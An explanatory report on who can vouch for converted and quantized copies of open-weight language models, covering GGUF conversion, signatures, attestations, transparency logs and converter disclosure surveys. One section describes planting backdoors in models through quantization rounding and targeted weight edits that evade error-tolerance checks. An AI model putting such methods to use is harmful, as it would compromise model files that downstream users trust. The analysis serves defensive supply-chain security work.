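# Who should vouch for converted and quantized copies of AI models

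## How a released model becomes the file that people run

An open-weight language model is a neural network whose developer publishes the trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone can download and run it on their own hardware. The organization that trains and releases the model is its publisher, and the full-precision files it uploads are the source weights. People who run models on laptops mostly use a smaller converted copy, usually made by a third party. Publishers have started to sign their source weights so that downloaders can confirm those files are genuine. Liu and Tsai (2026) explain in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that these signatures do not cover the converted copies.

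Who should vouch for the copy, if anyone, depends on what needs vouching for. This could be who made the file, whether it is a faithful copy (exactly what the stated conversion of the source weights produces), or whether it works and is safe. Establishing one of these may not establish the others.

### From upload to laptop

Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has about eight billion weights, each stored in 16 bits. Meta's repository for the model on Hugging Face, the main hosting site for open models, holds four large weight files, a configuration file with the model's dimensions, tokenizer files and a license. A model's size in bytes is the number of weights times the bits per weight, divided by eight. A model with 7 billion weights at 16 bits each therefore needs 7 × 16 / 8 = 14 gigabytes. At about 4.5 bits per weight, it needs a little under 4 gigabytes, which fits easily in an ordinary laptop's memory.

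According to llama.cpp's *quantize* guide, the manual for a tool that shrinks models, Llama 3.1 8B goes from 14.96 GiB to 4.58 GiB at a popular setting that averages 4.89 bits per weight. The smaller version also generates text about two and a half times as fast on the project's test machine, largely because the processor fetches fewer bytes from memory for each word fragment.

Turning a released model into the file that people run takes two commands. The first runs a script that converts the format. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* explains that the script reads the configuration file, picks the converter for the model's architecture, and renames and transforms the tensors (the named arrays that hold the weights). It then adds the vocabulary and writes everything to one file in GGUF, the format that llama.cpp reads. The second command quantizes the model by storing the weights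 in fewer bits each, and writes a second, smaller GGUF file.

Anyone can run both commands, but doing so is a chore for large models. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion weights, so the 16-bit input takes up around 810 gigabytes, while the finished copy takes up 249. It therefore makes sense for one person to convert the model and for everyone else to download the result.

Whoever converts the model then uploads the small file to Hugging Face or to a registry, and the user fetches it by typing a command or clicking a button in an app. Three popular apps, Ollama, LM Studio and Jan, all run on llama.cpp's engine (Sun, 2026, *Transformers now runs llama.cpp quants*). Georgi Gerganov released the engine in March 2023 to run a 4-bit model on a MacBook, with the warning "I have no idea if it works correctly" (Willison, 2026, *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of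 Local AI*). The project announced version 1.0.0 in November 2026.

Whoever is named on a download page may not have converted the model. In *Broken on Arrival*, Patodiya (2026) found that a quantized copy of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini in Ollama's library was byte-for-byte identical to two Hugging Face uploads under unrelated names. A third upload had identical weights but different metadata, so one conversion was reaching users through four download pages.

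### What quantization does to the weights

Quantization swaps each weight for a small integer, called a code, and gives a whole block of neighbouring weights a shared multiplier, called the scale. To run the model, the software multiplies code by scale and gets back something near the original number. Here is a toy block of four weights, with 4-bit codes that can run from −8 to 7, at two candidate scales:

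| Original weight | Code | Restored at scale 0.060 | Error | Restored at scale 0.063 | Error |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.31 | 5 | 0.300 | −0.010 | 0.315 | +0.005 |
| −0.12 | −2 | −0.120 | 0.000 | −0.126 | −0.006 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.060 | +0.010 | 0.063 | +0.013 |
| −0.44 | −7 | −0.420 | +0.020 | −0.441 | −0.001 |

Dividing the third weight, 0.05, by the first scale, 0.060, gives 0.83, which rounds to 1. Multiplying 1 by 0.060 then gives 0.060. The rounding error is 0.010, and nobody can recover the original 0.05 from the small file.

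The quantizer chooses a scale to minimize the block's total error. If that error is the sum of the squared errors, it is 0.00060 for the first scale and 0.00023 for the second, so the quantizer chooses the second, 0.063. The codes are the same with either scale, but all four restored weights differ slightly.

Some weights affect the model's output more than others, and an importance matrix (llama.cpp users call it an "imatrix") estimates which ones. To make it, the converter runs the model over a sample of text and records how strongly each part of the model responds. The quantizer then counts errors on the important weights more heavily. Suppose the sample text suggests that the third weight matters ten times as much as its neighbours. The weighted errors become 0.00150 and 0.00175, and the quantizer now picks 0.060. A different sample text can therefore produce a different file from the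 same source weights, even if every converter is honest. llama.cpp's manual marks the importance matrix as "highly recommended", and the llama.cpp guide from Qwen, Alibaba's model team, suggests one to users who find the rounding errors too large.

Real blocks are bigger. In the Q4_K format, a block has 32 weights and a minimum as well as a scale, and eight blocks form a superblock of 256 weights. The scales and minimums are why the format uses 4.5 bits per weight instead of 4. The 256 4-bit codes take 1,024 bits and the scales and minimums add 128, which makes 1,152 bits, or 4.5 per weight.

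The popular setting Q4_K_M is a recipe that assigns a number format to each tensor. It puts most tensors in Q4_K and keeps some of the sensitive ones at higher precision, which accounts for the 4.89 bits above. Converters can also override the format of individual tensors, so two files with the same label may follow different recipes. Even repeating a conversion with the same recipe may not produce an identical file. The search for the best scale uses floating-point arithmetic, and Liu and Tsai point out that the resulting scales can vary slightly with the compiler or processor.

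### What else the file carries

The GGUF format, specified by the ggml project that underlies llama.cpp, is designed so that a user needs only one file to load a model. Besides the weights, a typical file contains a tokenizer, a chat template and labelled metadata values, all of which affect what the model does.

The tokenizer turns text into the numbered fragments that the model learned from. If the numbering or the splitting rule is wrong, the model receives different input from what the user typed. Patodiya found that 26 of 305 files in Ollama's library lacked the field that names the splitting rule. For one small coding model among them, the fallback rule changed 6 to 8 percent of the fragments in the test prompts, mostly indentation and spacing. Other models in the group worked anyway, so the effect on a given file is hard to predict.

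The chat template is a short program that turns a conversation into a single stretch of text in the format the model needs. This format differs between models. NobodyWho's *whats in a gguf* shows that Google's Gemma 4 and Liquid AI's LFM2 use different markers to open and close a turn, and that one labels the model's side "model" while the other uses "assistant". The wrong template can make a model perform much worse. Patodiya ran two community-made copies of the coding model deepseek-coder-6.7B that had no chat template, so the software used a generic one. They solved 16 and 18 of 164 programming tasks. With the right template and the same weights, they solved 98 and 101.

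Some metadata values are settings that control how the engine runs the model. In a mixture-of-experts model, for instance, one integer sets how many of the model's sub-networks help produce each fragment of text. llama.cpp's quantizing tool can overwrite that integer, or any other metadata value, and can also remove whole layers.

Other metadata fields are only labels. The specification has optional text fields for the name of whoever quantized the model and for links to the model it came from. A converter can write anything in them.

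### Who makes the copies

Some copies come from automated services. Hugging Face's Safetensors conversion bot converts weights from an older format that can hide executable code to Safetensors, which cannot, and proposes the result to the repository's owner. Hugging Face's *GGUF My Repo* does the GGUF conversion and quantization described above for people who don't want to install anything. It picks up the latest llama.cpp code every six hours, so two users a day apart may get files made by different versions of the software. Its configuration requests broad permission to read, write and manage the user's repositories. MLX Community's *MLX-my-repo* is a similar service for Apple's MLX format, and it publishes its output under the name of the user who requested it.

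People also get quantized models from registries. The Ollama app, for example, has an official library that offers quantized copies of other organizations' models under short names. A user who types one of those names may never learn who quantized the model.

Volunteers and small firms also convert models. PyTorchKR's *Hugging Face Transformers, 이제 GGUF 가중치도 지원하여 바로 불러와 실행 가능* (2026) lists the uploader bartowski, the company Unsloth and the group LM Studio Community among the main suppliers of GGUF files, alongside the llama.cpp team. That team joined Hugging Face in February 2026, so one company now employs the quantizer's authors, runs a conversion service and hosts most of the converted files.

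Converters can do much more than change a model's file format. Unsloth, for example, builds its own calibration text, publishes the resulting importance matrix and chooses number formats layer by layer for each model. It left a speed-up component out of its smallest Qwen3.8 files to save about 500 megabytes, and it has repaired chat templates that it considered broken. A repaired template may well be an improvement, but it is also a deliberate departure from the release. Unsloth counted 5.1 million downloads of its Qwen3.8 files in five days. Publishers sometimes cooperate with converters. In its *Qwen4 35B-A3B* guide, Unsloth thanks Qwen for "day zero access" to that model.

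Some publishers make converted copies themselves. Liquid AI's *LFM3-1.7B-GGUF* page offers the company's own GGUF files, with commands for llama.cpp and Docker and buttons for LM Studio and Jan. A quantized copy that the publisher issues is an official quantization.

### Hashes, signatures, attestations and logs

Any scheme for vouching for these files will draw on a few standard tools.

A hash is a short fingerprint that a fixed calculation produces from a file. The same bytes always give the same hash. Changing even one bit gives a completely different hash. For a modern hash function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to build a second file that matches a given hash.

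To create a digital signature, the signer combines a hash with a private key that nobody else has. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Tools such as Sigstore Model Signing hash every file in a model release and sign the list of hashes. A valid signature shows that the key holder signed exactly those bytes.

An attestation is a signed statement about how a file was made, not just who published it. A build service might sign a statement listing the version of the quantizer it ran and the hashes of the input and output files. Some processors have protected areas that can sign such statements about the programs they run, so the machine's owner cannot simply make one up.

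A transparency log is a public record in which new entries can be added but old ones cannot be removed unnoticed. The operator links the entries with hashes, so changing an old entry also changes the log's current fingerprint, and outsiders who kept an earlier fingerprint can detect the change. Web browsers use such logs to expose fraudulent website certificates. A log lets the owner of a stolen key discover signatures they never made, though it does not stop anyone from signing a bad file.

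Conversion breaks the publisher's signature because the signature depends on the hashes of the original files. Meta's four weight files each have their own hash. The GGUF file is a single file with renamed tensors and an embedded tokenizer, so its hash matches none of the four. This happens even when the conversion does no rounding, and editing a single metadata field in a signed GGUF file would also invalidate its signature. Signatures are meant to work this way, since one that stayed valid after strangers had rewritten the file would be useless. But the user is left with a file the publisher never signed, because the publisher's signature covers only the original files, which the user doesn't have.

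### Four possible answers

There are four main proposals for what should fill that gap.

1. The converter re-signs. Whoever makes the copy signs it with their own identity and becomes a party that users have to trust, in addition to the publisher.

2. Witnesses confirm the conversion. The converter publishes a manifest, a signed list of the exact inputs and settings, and a party or device other than the converter confirms that they lead to this file. The witness might do a rebuild, repeating the conversion and comparing the result byte for byte, or it might be the machine that ran the conversion, which then issues an attestation.

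3. The publisher issues the copies. It quantizes its own model and signs the small files along with the large ones, so that users can rely on a party they already trust for the source weights.

4. Provenance ends at the converter. The publisher's signature covers the source weights and nobody formally vouches for anything downstream. Users go by the uploader's reputation, test the file themselves, or convert the source weights on their own machines.

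## What a signature on a converted copy proves

If converters re-sign their copies, each valid signature ties a converter's identity to the signed bytes, which can contain anything from a bare file hash to a page of test results. The signature's value to users therefore depends on what the converter stated by signing.

### Four statements a signer could make

Someone who signs a quantized copy could be making any of these statements:

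- a publication statement: "I published this file"
- a process statement: "I made it from these source weights in this way"
- a rebuild statement: "I repeated the conversion and got the same bytes"
- a test statement: "I tested it and it works"

The publication statement is about who vouches for the file. The process and rebuild statements are about whether it is a faithful copy, and the test statement is about whether it works and is safe.

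*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), similarly sorts signed claims about models into integrity claims (this model has this hash), provenance claims (this process made it from these inputs) and property claims (for example, it got this score on this test). All three end with the words "as attested by identity A". A signed provenance claim therefore proves that A described a process, but A may have described it wrongly. CoSAI has no separate category for a rebuild statement, which is a provenance claim that a second party has confirmed by repeating the process.

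The statements also differ in who could discover that one is false. transparency.dev's *How to design a verifiable system* recommends identifying who makes a claim, who relies on it and who can check it for any signing scheme. *Claimant model*, from the transparency log project Sigsum, applies this method to a plain signed checksum. The signer claims that a file has a certain hash and that nobody else produced it, and only the signer can check that. If the signer instead claims that the file is the output of a reproducible build and points to the source, Sigsum says any interested party could check the claim. Replacing a publication statement with a process statement similarly opens a converter's claim to outside checking. Outsiders can do very little to check "I published this file", but they can try to repeat a conversion if the converter describes it in enough detail.

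### Signing a model and checking the signature

The main tool for signing models is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation, which works on the security of open-source software. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a signature format that works with any type of model file, so a volunteer can use it for a GGUF file just as a publisher can for source weights. Signing goes like this:

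1. The tool hashes every file in the model's folder and lists each file path with its hash. If the volunteer's folder holds one GGUF file and a README, the list has two lines.
2. It puts the list into a statement in a standard format called in-toto, which has room for further fields.
3. The volunteer signs the statement. According to Red Hat's *Model Transparency*, the guide to that company's build of the tool, they can use a private key or a certificate, or log in to a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account through Sigstore, an open-source signing service. After a login, Sigstore issues a certificate that names the account and soon expires, so the volunteer has no long-term key to guard.
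4. If the volunteer signed through Sigstore, the service also adds an entry to its public transparency log and returns proof that the entry is there.
5. The tool saves the signed statement and the material for checking it in a small separate file, which the volunteer uploads next to the model. The GGUF file itself doesn't change.

One signature covers the whole list. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that signing each file separately would let somebody mix properly signed files from different releases into a model that nobody intended. This risk is smaller for a single-file format like GGUF.

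To check the signature, the user gives the tool the folder, the signature file, the identity they expect and the login provider the signer used. The tool confirms that the signature is valid, that the certificate names the expected identity and that the log contains the entry. Then it hashes the files on disk and compares them with the signed list. In Red Hat's demonstration with a small IBM model, the first check succeeds. The second fails with "Signature mismatch" after the demonstrator deletes the configuration file.

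The tool can't determine whom the user should trust. According to the documentation of Sigstore's *model_signing* library, hashing and signing have default settings, but verification has no sensible default and the user must configure it. A company can publish its signing identity in its own documentation, as IBM does on its *Signature verification* page. A volunteer who works under a pseudonym may have nowhere to publish one except the model's download page. An attacker who takes over that page can replace the file, the signature and the published identity together. Users who wrote down the old identity would notice, but new users would not.

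A model hub could handle both signing and checking. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype on Google's hub Kaggle that automatically signs each upload under the uploader's account, checks the signature and marks the model as "signed". Uploaders keep using the same upload tools and don't have to learn about keys. But if every uploader gets the mark, it shows only that a particular account uploaded the file, so users still have to decide whether to trust that account.

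### Why a tampered copy passes the same check

None of these steps involves the source weights. The tool hashes whatever is in the folder.

A volunteer can sign both an honest copy of a model and a copy with a few altered weights, and both signatures will pass the check under the same name. Each signature will fail on the other copy, but neither shows which copy is honest. Liu and Tsai raise this as an objection to the suggestion that quantizers should sign their output. A cheating quantizer's signature on a file with a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular input switches on) is as valid as an honest quantizer's signature. No signature links the publisher's files to the converter's, because the two parties sign different bytes with different identities.

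In its case for model signing, Google assumes that the training infrastructure is trustworthy. If it is, a signature made during training lets every later user confirm that they have the model the developers produced. For a converted copy, the equivalent assumption is that the converter's machine converted the model faithfully, which is what the user wanted to check.

A signature doesn't establish authorship either, because anyone who downloads a GGUF file can sign it. Each uploader of the identical Phi-3.5-mini copies that Patodiya found could add a valid signature, even though presumably only one person ran the conversion. CoSAI lists protection against misattribution as a benefit of signing, but this protection only stops a stranger from signing as Qwen. The stranger can still sign Qwen's file as their own.

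### Four ways a copy can go wrong

A dishonest converter alters the model on purpose. An honest converter can lose control of an account or a conversion service to an attacker, who then publishes altered files under the converter's name. The source weights can be malicious, so that an honest conversion carries the harm into the copy. And an honest converter can do the job badly, for instance by leaving out the chat template. The four statements help to very different degrees:

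| Case | Publication statement | Process statement | Rebuild statement | Test statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonest converter | Shows whom to blame once someone finds the harm | May be false, but gives others something to check | Exposes altered weights | Catches clumsy changes, but can miss a backdoor |
| Account or service taken over | Helps if the attacker can't sign as the converter | Helps under the same condition | Exposes altered weights | Catches clumsy changes, but can miss a backdoor |
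| Malicious source weights | No help | Shows which copies come from the bad release | No help, since the rebuild matches | Helps if the tester looks for the right behaviour |
| Honest but poor conversion | Shows whom to tell | May reveal the bad setting | No help, since the rebuild matches | Helps if the tests cover the fault |

The rebuild and test columns are for signatures by someone independent of the converter, since a dishonest converter could invent both results. Even with an independent rebuild, a dishonest converter could still supply harmful inputs, because the importance matrix, the chat template and the metadata usually come from the converter. Liu and Tsai note that a rebuild can confirm which importance matrix went into a file, but not that the matrix is benign. The rebuild will also match if the converter openly lists a harmful chat template among the inputs.

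How well a signature protects against a takeover depends largely on what the attacker controls. If they can replace files on the hub but can't sign as the converter, the replaced file fails the signature check. If the hub automatically signs uploads under the uploader's account, as in the Kaggle prototype, an attacker with one stolen login can both change the page and sign files as the converter. A converter who signs with a separate key or account is better protected.

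Sigstore doesn't stop an attacker who has the signer's login. According to Sigstore's *Security Model*, its certificate authority accepts a valid login token as proof that someone owns an email address. Sigstore's *Threat Model* states that the service will issue certificates to a compromised account, and that these certificates can be detected if somebody monitors Sigstore's log. Red Hat advises signers to watch the log for their own identity, but a volunteer who converts models as a hobby may never set up that monitoring.

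Monitoring would miss a takeover in which an attacker changes only the quantizing software inside an automated service. The service would keep converting models and signing the results on its usual schedule, so the owner would expect every log entry. Rebuilding a copy on a clean machine could expose the altered files, and so could a user who notices odd behaviour.

### Whom the user must trust, and who can revoke

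Suppose Qwen releases a model, a volunteer quantizes it with llama.cpp, and a registry copies the quantized file into its library, where a user downloads it. No matter who vouches for the copy, the user has to trust Qwen for the source weights and llama.cpp's developers for the quantizer. The table lists who else the user must trust under each of the four answers.

| Answer | Additional trusted parties | Who can revoke |
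|---|---|---|
| The converter re-signs | The volunteer (honesty, skill and account security); the login provider and signing service | The volunteer |
| Witnesses confirm the conversion | At least one honest witness, or the maker of the protected processor; the volunteer, for the importance matrix, template and metadata | The volunteer can withdraw the manifest; a witness can withdraw its confirmation or report a mismatch |
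| The publisher issues the copy | The login provider and signing service, if Qwen uses them | Qwen |
| Nobody vouches | The volunteer and the registry; nobody else if the user converts the source weights | Nobody, since there is no signed statement; the volunteer and the registry can delete the file |

The registry appears only in the last row because a signature travels with the file. If the registry copies the bytes unchanged and the user checks the signature, the registry can't alter the model unnoticed. It can still offer an old version, such as one from before the volunteer fixed a broken template, because the old signature remains valid. If the registry edits the file at all, it has to sign the new version itself, and the user has to trust both the registry and the volunteer. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes how each transformation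 of a model requires new hashes and a new signature, which adds to the checks needed along the chain.

A signer can withdraw support for a particular file, but the signature stays in the log. Sigstore's certificates expire so soon that there is little point in revoking them. Sigstore's *Don’t Panic* guide explains that verification can take withdrawn support into account, and that the log helps an organization work out afterwards how far a compromise reached. Only users whose software checks for withdrawals will learn of one. CoSAI recommends verifying a model right before loading it, as well as after the download. A laptop user who checks once and then runs the same file for a year would miss any withdrawal made after that check.

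Qwen can announce that a release is faulty and withdraw its own signature, but it can't withdraw the volunteer's. If the volunteer has signed only a publication statement, the user's software also has no reliable way to tell that the copy came from the faulty release. A process statement would let the software trace the copy to that release because it includes the hash of the source weights, even if nobody ever repeated the conversion.

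### What the specifications offer a converter

Under CoSAI's guidance, a consumer who makes a new model from an existing one becomes a producer too. CoSAI lists quantization among the changes after which the producer must sign the result, preferably with a process statement. At the first of its three maturity levels, organizations sign files. At the second, they also link each model's signature to the models it came from, and at the third they add structured statements that software can check against a policy. A converter who has verified the publisher's signature can record that in their own statement.

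CoSAI is less careful about hubs when it writes that signing "completely eliminated" the risk of a malicious or compromised distributor altering a model. It also suggests that a hub might adapt a model to a new format before redistributing it, which would make the hub a converter and bring the risk back.

The standard tool supports only the lowest of CoSAI's three levels. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, which announced version 1.0 of the tool, calls trusted provenance a future step. Maruseac and colleagues mark the fields for custom information as "future support coming", and the guide to Red Hat's 2026 build still describes them as a future feature. A volunteer who runs the signing command today makes a publication statement. To make a process statement, they have to write it in another format, which users may not have software to read.

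A more specific proposal, *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), defines signed records for each stage from training data to a model's output, including one for quantization. Raza Sharif of the London company CyberSecAI submitted it as an Internet-Draft, the format for proposals to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardizes internet protocols. Version 00, submitted in March 2026, expired on 2 October. Version 01, the latest that Liu and Tsai cite, dates from 26 August and will expire by late February 2027, because drafts last at most six months. They list it as an individual submission outside any IETF stream, so it has no standing as a standard.

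In version 00, the quantization record contains:

- the hash and signature of the source weights
- the name of the quantization method, such as "gguf-q4_k_m"
- the hash of the quantized file
- the name and hash of the quantizing program
- for each layer, the hashes before and after quantization, the largest error and the mean squared error

This is a process statement, and it would give Qwen the link missing from the example above. It doesn't fully specify how to rebuild the copy, because it has no fields for the importance matrix or the build environment. The procedure for checking a whole chain of records has no step for the quantization record, and the revocation rules cover only the keys that sign a model's outputs.

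### Whether error figures would expose tampering

The per-layer errors are the most ambitious part of Sharif's record. A verifier compares them with the acceptable range for the quantization method and rejects the file if they exceed it. Sharif suggests that unusually high errors in particular layers may be a sign of malicious changes.

The signer calculates the error figures, so a dishonest converter can report whatever looks normal. The sample record in version 00 of the draft accidentally includes figures that can't both be right. It gives a layer a largest error of 0.0012 and a mean squared error of 0.00003. If no error exceeds 0.0012, the mean squared error can't exceed 0.0012² = 0.00000144, and the sample figure is about 21 times that limit. Software could easily reject a contradiction like this one, but a careful liar would report consistent figures. To catch a careful liar, the verifier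 has to download the source weights and recalculate the errors, and might as well then try to repeat the conversion and compare the bytes.

Tampering can also go undetected when the figures are correct. Suppose the rounding errors in an untampered copy are spread evenly between minus half a step and plus half a step, where a step is the gap between neighbouring codes. The mean squared error is then 1/12, or 0.0833, in units of a squared step. Moving a weight one step in a random direction adds 1 to its expected squared error. A converter who does this to one weight in every thousand in each layer alters eight million weights in an eight-billion-weight model, but raises each layer's mean squared error by only 1.2 percent, from 0.0833 to 0.0843.

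A threshold tight enough to catch this would probably also reject legitimate copies. Using an importance matrix leads to larger errors on unimportant weights, and in the previous section's toy block it more than doubled the plain squared error. The effect will be much smaller over a whole layer, but the acceptable range must still allow for it.

The largest error in a layer isn't a much better warning sign. It tends to come from the block with the biggest scale, and a weight in a block with less than a third of that scale can move a whole quantization step without producing a larger error.

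An attacker can also choose which weights to change. At a scale of 0.060, a weight of 0.149 lies almost halfway between codes 2 and 3. Rounding down restores it as 0.120, an error of 0.029, and rounding up restores it as 0.180, an error of 0.031. The errors are nearly equal, but the restored weights are 0.060 apart. In *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors by controlling only the direction of rounding, with success rates near 100 percent in most of their experiments and little loss of accuracy. Their paper is older than Sharif's draft and doesn't test the draft's thresholds, but the attack works within the small errors that quantization normally makes.

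Liu and Tsai tested a related trick on a small Qwen model. They edited the stored numbers for a single word fragment and kept every edit below the threshold of their own statistical check. The edited model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The trick worked on two of the three prompts they tried. They conclude that similar targeted edits could get past a check based on error tolerances, like the one in Sharif's draft.

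Error figures don't help against malicious source weights. Sharif's list of threats includes models that seem harmless at full precision but misbehave once quantized. An attacker can prepare such a model and leave the quantizing to an honest converter, whose rounding errors will be ordinary. The figures could still reveal a layer from a different model, a corrupted tensor or a badly wrong scale, so they are more useful against accidents than against a capable attacker.

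### How much re-signing is worth

Re-signing takes little effort. A volunteer runs one command per release, or none if the hub signs uploads, and can keep making files as before. The user hashes a file they already have, whereas anyone repeating the conversion would first have to obtain the much larger source weights.

A signature also helps users detect changes made to a file after it leaves the converter. A registry might swap the file, a mirror might hold a damaged copy, or an intruder might alter it in the hub's storage. In each case, the check will fail if the user verifies the signature against the right identity. People who get their models through several re-uploads benefit most.

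Signatures make signers more accountable over time. A log of signatures is a lasting record of what each identity has released. If someone finds a bad file, others can look up what else that identity signed, and the signer can't plausibly deny the connection without admitting that their account was stolen. A volunteer with years of good releases would risk their reputation by signing a bad one. CoSAI relies on this accountability, with users choosing whom to trust and trusting an identity less if it turns out to have made a false claim.

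A converter who signs the statement "I published this" is telling the truth even if the file was tampered with. A long record without complaints is therefore weaker evidence of trustworthiness than it seems, because it may only mean that nobody compared the copies with their source weights. Without that comparison, people would have to notice the harm while using the model, and a well-made backdoor does nothing until its trigger appears. The record also belongs to an account, which can change hands.

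A known name is a reason to expect a faithful copy, but it isn't evidence that a particular file is one. Re-signing is still worth doing because it takes little effort, and converters who do it should sign a process statement that includes the hash of the source weights, the quantizer version and the settings. This adds a few lines and a risk that a publication statement avoids, because anyone who repeats the conversion and gets different bytes can publicly ask why. The difference may have an innocent cause, such as a compiler setting that the converter didn't think to write down.

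## Who makes the copies and what they disclose

Surveys of Hugging Face give a rough idea of how many converters users rely on and what those converters write down about their work. The number of converters affects how practical it is for them to sign their work, and anyone else who wants to check it needs what they wrote down.

### A few large converters and a long tail

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) provides the most careful count, based on Hugging Face's internal download logs. Raw download counts are misleading because automated software repeatedly fetches the same older models. The study therefore counts at most one download per user per day and excludes models with fewer than 200 downloads. Its rankings also exclude models more than a year old.

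On this measure, LM Studio Community supplied 16.4 percent of downloads between August 2024 and August 2025, more than any other account. Comfy, which repackages image and video models among others, supplied 5.4 percent, and MLX Community supplied 2.6 percent. These three repackagers together supplied over 22 percent, according to the study, but only part of that was quantized language models. DeepSeek and Qwen, which train their own models, supplied 9.6 percent and 4.6 percent.

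Longpre and colleagues also estimate that quantized models made up 1.1 percent of downloads in 2023, 3.8 percent in 2024 and 12.2 percent in 2025. These figures come from a different sample, the 200 most popular models of each week, which human annotators labelled. That sample covers about half of all downloads and misses the less popular copies, so the 12.2 percent and the 22 percent aren't directly comparable. Quantized models are also hard to count automatically, because Hugging Face has no single field that marks them. *Learning From the Best* (2026) had to search names and tags for terms such as "gguf" and "4bit", and exclude "unquantized".

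The newer figures are mostly counts of repositories. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) summarizes Hugging Face's own analysis of January to August 2026, which found that the number of repositories labelled GGUF grew by 464 percent in seven months, while the number labelled for Transformers, Hugging Face's own model library, grew by 16 percent. The analysis also found 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models, of which Qwen itself had published 54, or about 0.2 percent. Most of the others probably have hardly any users, since 1.5 percent of all repositories on the site account for 99.2 percent of downloads.

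Some converters are now large enough that other people build on their copies. The same analysis, as quoted by Constellation Research, ranks Unsloth as the third-largest source of derivative models, after Qwen and Google. A fault in one of Unsloth's copies could therefore end up in models built from it. Chip companies convert models too. According to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, on the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, AMD uploaded many converted versions of very large models in early 2026 without releasing an original model of that size.

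### What download counts leave out

Hugging Face's figures don't include downloads from Ollama's registry, so they miss one of the main ways people get quantized models. They also count downloads rather than use, so someone who downloads a model once and runs it daily for a year counts the same as someone who deletes it after an hour.

The logs in the 2025 study cover only models that were still public when the researchers collected the data, so they omit converters who had already deleted their repositories. Some of the study's charts also credit each download of an adapted model to whoever trained the original. This is reasonable for measuring Qwen's influence, but it leaves out the converters.

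Even an accurate count wouldn't show how many people chose a converter. The makers of the LM Studio app run LM Studio Community, so much of that account's share may reflect what the app offers first. In its spring survey, Hugging Face (2026) wrote that intermediaries such as quantizers "now steer a meaningful portion of what typical users can run".

### Many copies of one model, almost none identical

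A popular model can have dozens of converted copies. Hugging Face's page for ggml-org's *Qwen3-32B-GGUF* lists 135 quantized versions of that model. *Qwen 3.6 27B GGUF Quality Benchmark* (oobabooga, 2026) compared 87 files from seven uploaders, all made from one model. One uploader, bartowski, supplied 26 of them in different sizes and number formats.

Although many copies are available, users can almost never check one converter's file against another's. *EvoCache* (Wang and Buyya, 2026) examined the 1,000 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on 22 August 2026. Of the 100 most popular models in that set, 61 were available from at least two independent uploaders, with a median of three. The paper also grouped files that had the same model and quantization setting but different uploaders. In 724 of the 738 groups, no two uploaders had an identical file.

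Wang and Buyya also made 42 detailed comparisons between copies of small models. In 19 of them, at least 90 percent of the one-mebibyte chunks were the same in both files, while in the other 23, at most 41.8 percent were. In each of those 23, the two converters had used different importance matrices, or only one had used a matrix. In 12 of the 23, the converters had also chosen different number formats for some tensors.

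When two copies of a model don't match, it's usually because two honest converters made different choices. A mismatch is evidence of tampering only if both converters have disclosed their choices and those choices are the same.

### What converters write down

In August 2026, Liu and Tsai surveyed what converters disclose in the 200 GGUF repositories with the most downloads over the previous 30 days. Two contained no GGUF weights, which left 198 repositories from 61 accounts. The researchers scored one file from each, choosing the Q4_K_M copy where there was one. They needed only the first 8 to 16 megabytes of each file, because GGUF stores metadata at the beginning.

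To pass, a repository had to give a stranger everything needed to repeat the quantization:

- access to the full-precision weights
- the version of the quantizer
- the importance matrix, if the converter used one
- the build environment

None of the 198 passed, but many disclosed some of these inputs:

| What a stranger could find | Repositories (of 198) |
|---|---:|
| Full-precision weights and any importance matrix, counting weights in the base model's repository | 148 |
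| The same, but with the full-precision weights in the converter's own repository as a GGUF file | 111 |
| The llama.cpp release, on the model card | 19 |
| A record of the build environment in the file's metadata | 0 |
| All four inputs | 0 |

The figure of 148 is generous because it includes any repository whose listed base model has public full-precision weights. For a copy of a fine-tuned model, the listed base may be the parent model, and the fine-tuned weights may not be public. The stricter figure of 111 avoids this problem, but the converter usually made the full-precision GGUF file it relies on, so anyone who starts from that file is trusting the converter's first step.

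The scoring is also lenient about importance matrices. If a file had no record of a matrix, Liu and Tsai assumed that the converter hadn't used one, although llama.cpp's quantizer has an option to leave the record out. They found importance-matrix keys in 62 files. The quantizer writes these keys itself, and they include the matrix's path on the converter's disk. Other people can't use that path to confirm that they have the right matrix, because they would need a hash of the file.

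A published matrix can also be incomplete. In August 2026, a user reported on the Hugging Face page for bartowski's copies of Qwen3.8-27B that the matrix had no entries for one part of the model, which made rebuilds at a very small setting fail. The user could find the gap only because bartowski had published the matrix.

### Why nobody records the build environment

The build environment is missing partly because GGUF has no standard field for the llama.cpp release, the compiler, the compiler's floating-point settings or the processor type. Its `general.quantization_version` field gives the revision of the quantization format, not the version of the software. No file could have passed on its standard metadata alone, so a score of zero isn't good evidence that converters are careless.

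Liu and Tsai therefore also searched the model cards, the descriptions that uploaders write for their repositories. Nineteen cards gave the llama.cpp release, and 18 of those came from the standard templates of two accounts. Sixty cards mentioned platforms such as Apple Silicon, but only for running the model. One card gave some of the build flags. No card gave the compiler, the processor type or the floating-point setting used for quantization.

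Converters could have disclosed more, since they can write whatever they like on a model card, but the success of the two templates suggests that disclosure depends mostly on what happens automatically. llama.cpp's quantizer prints its build number and compiler on the screen when it starts, and already writes the importance-matrix keys into the file. If it also saved the build details in the file, every converter who updated the software would disclose most of the missing information without extra work.

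The gap matters for most popular files. In 154 of the 198, the quantizer had probably searched for the best scales, which is the step that depends on the machine. It isn't clear whether the environment affects the other 44. Despite the gap, Liu and Tsai reproduced a few of the files by trying likely environments.

### Who signs, and what "verified" means

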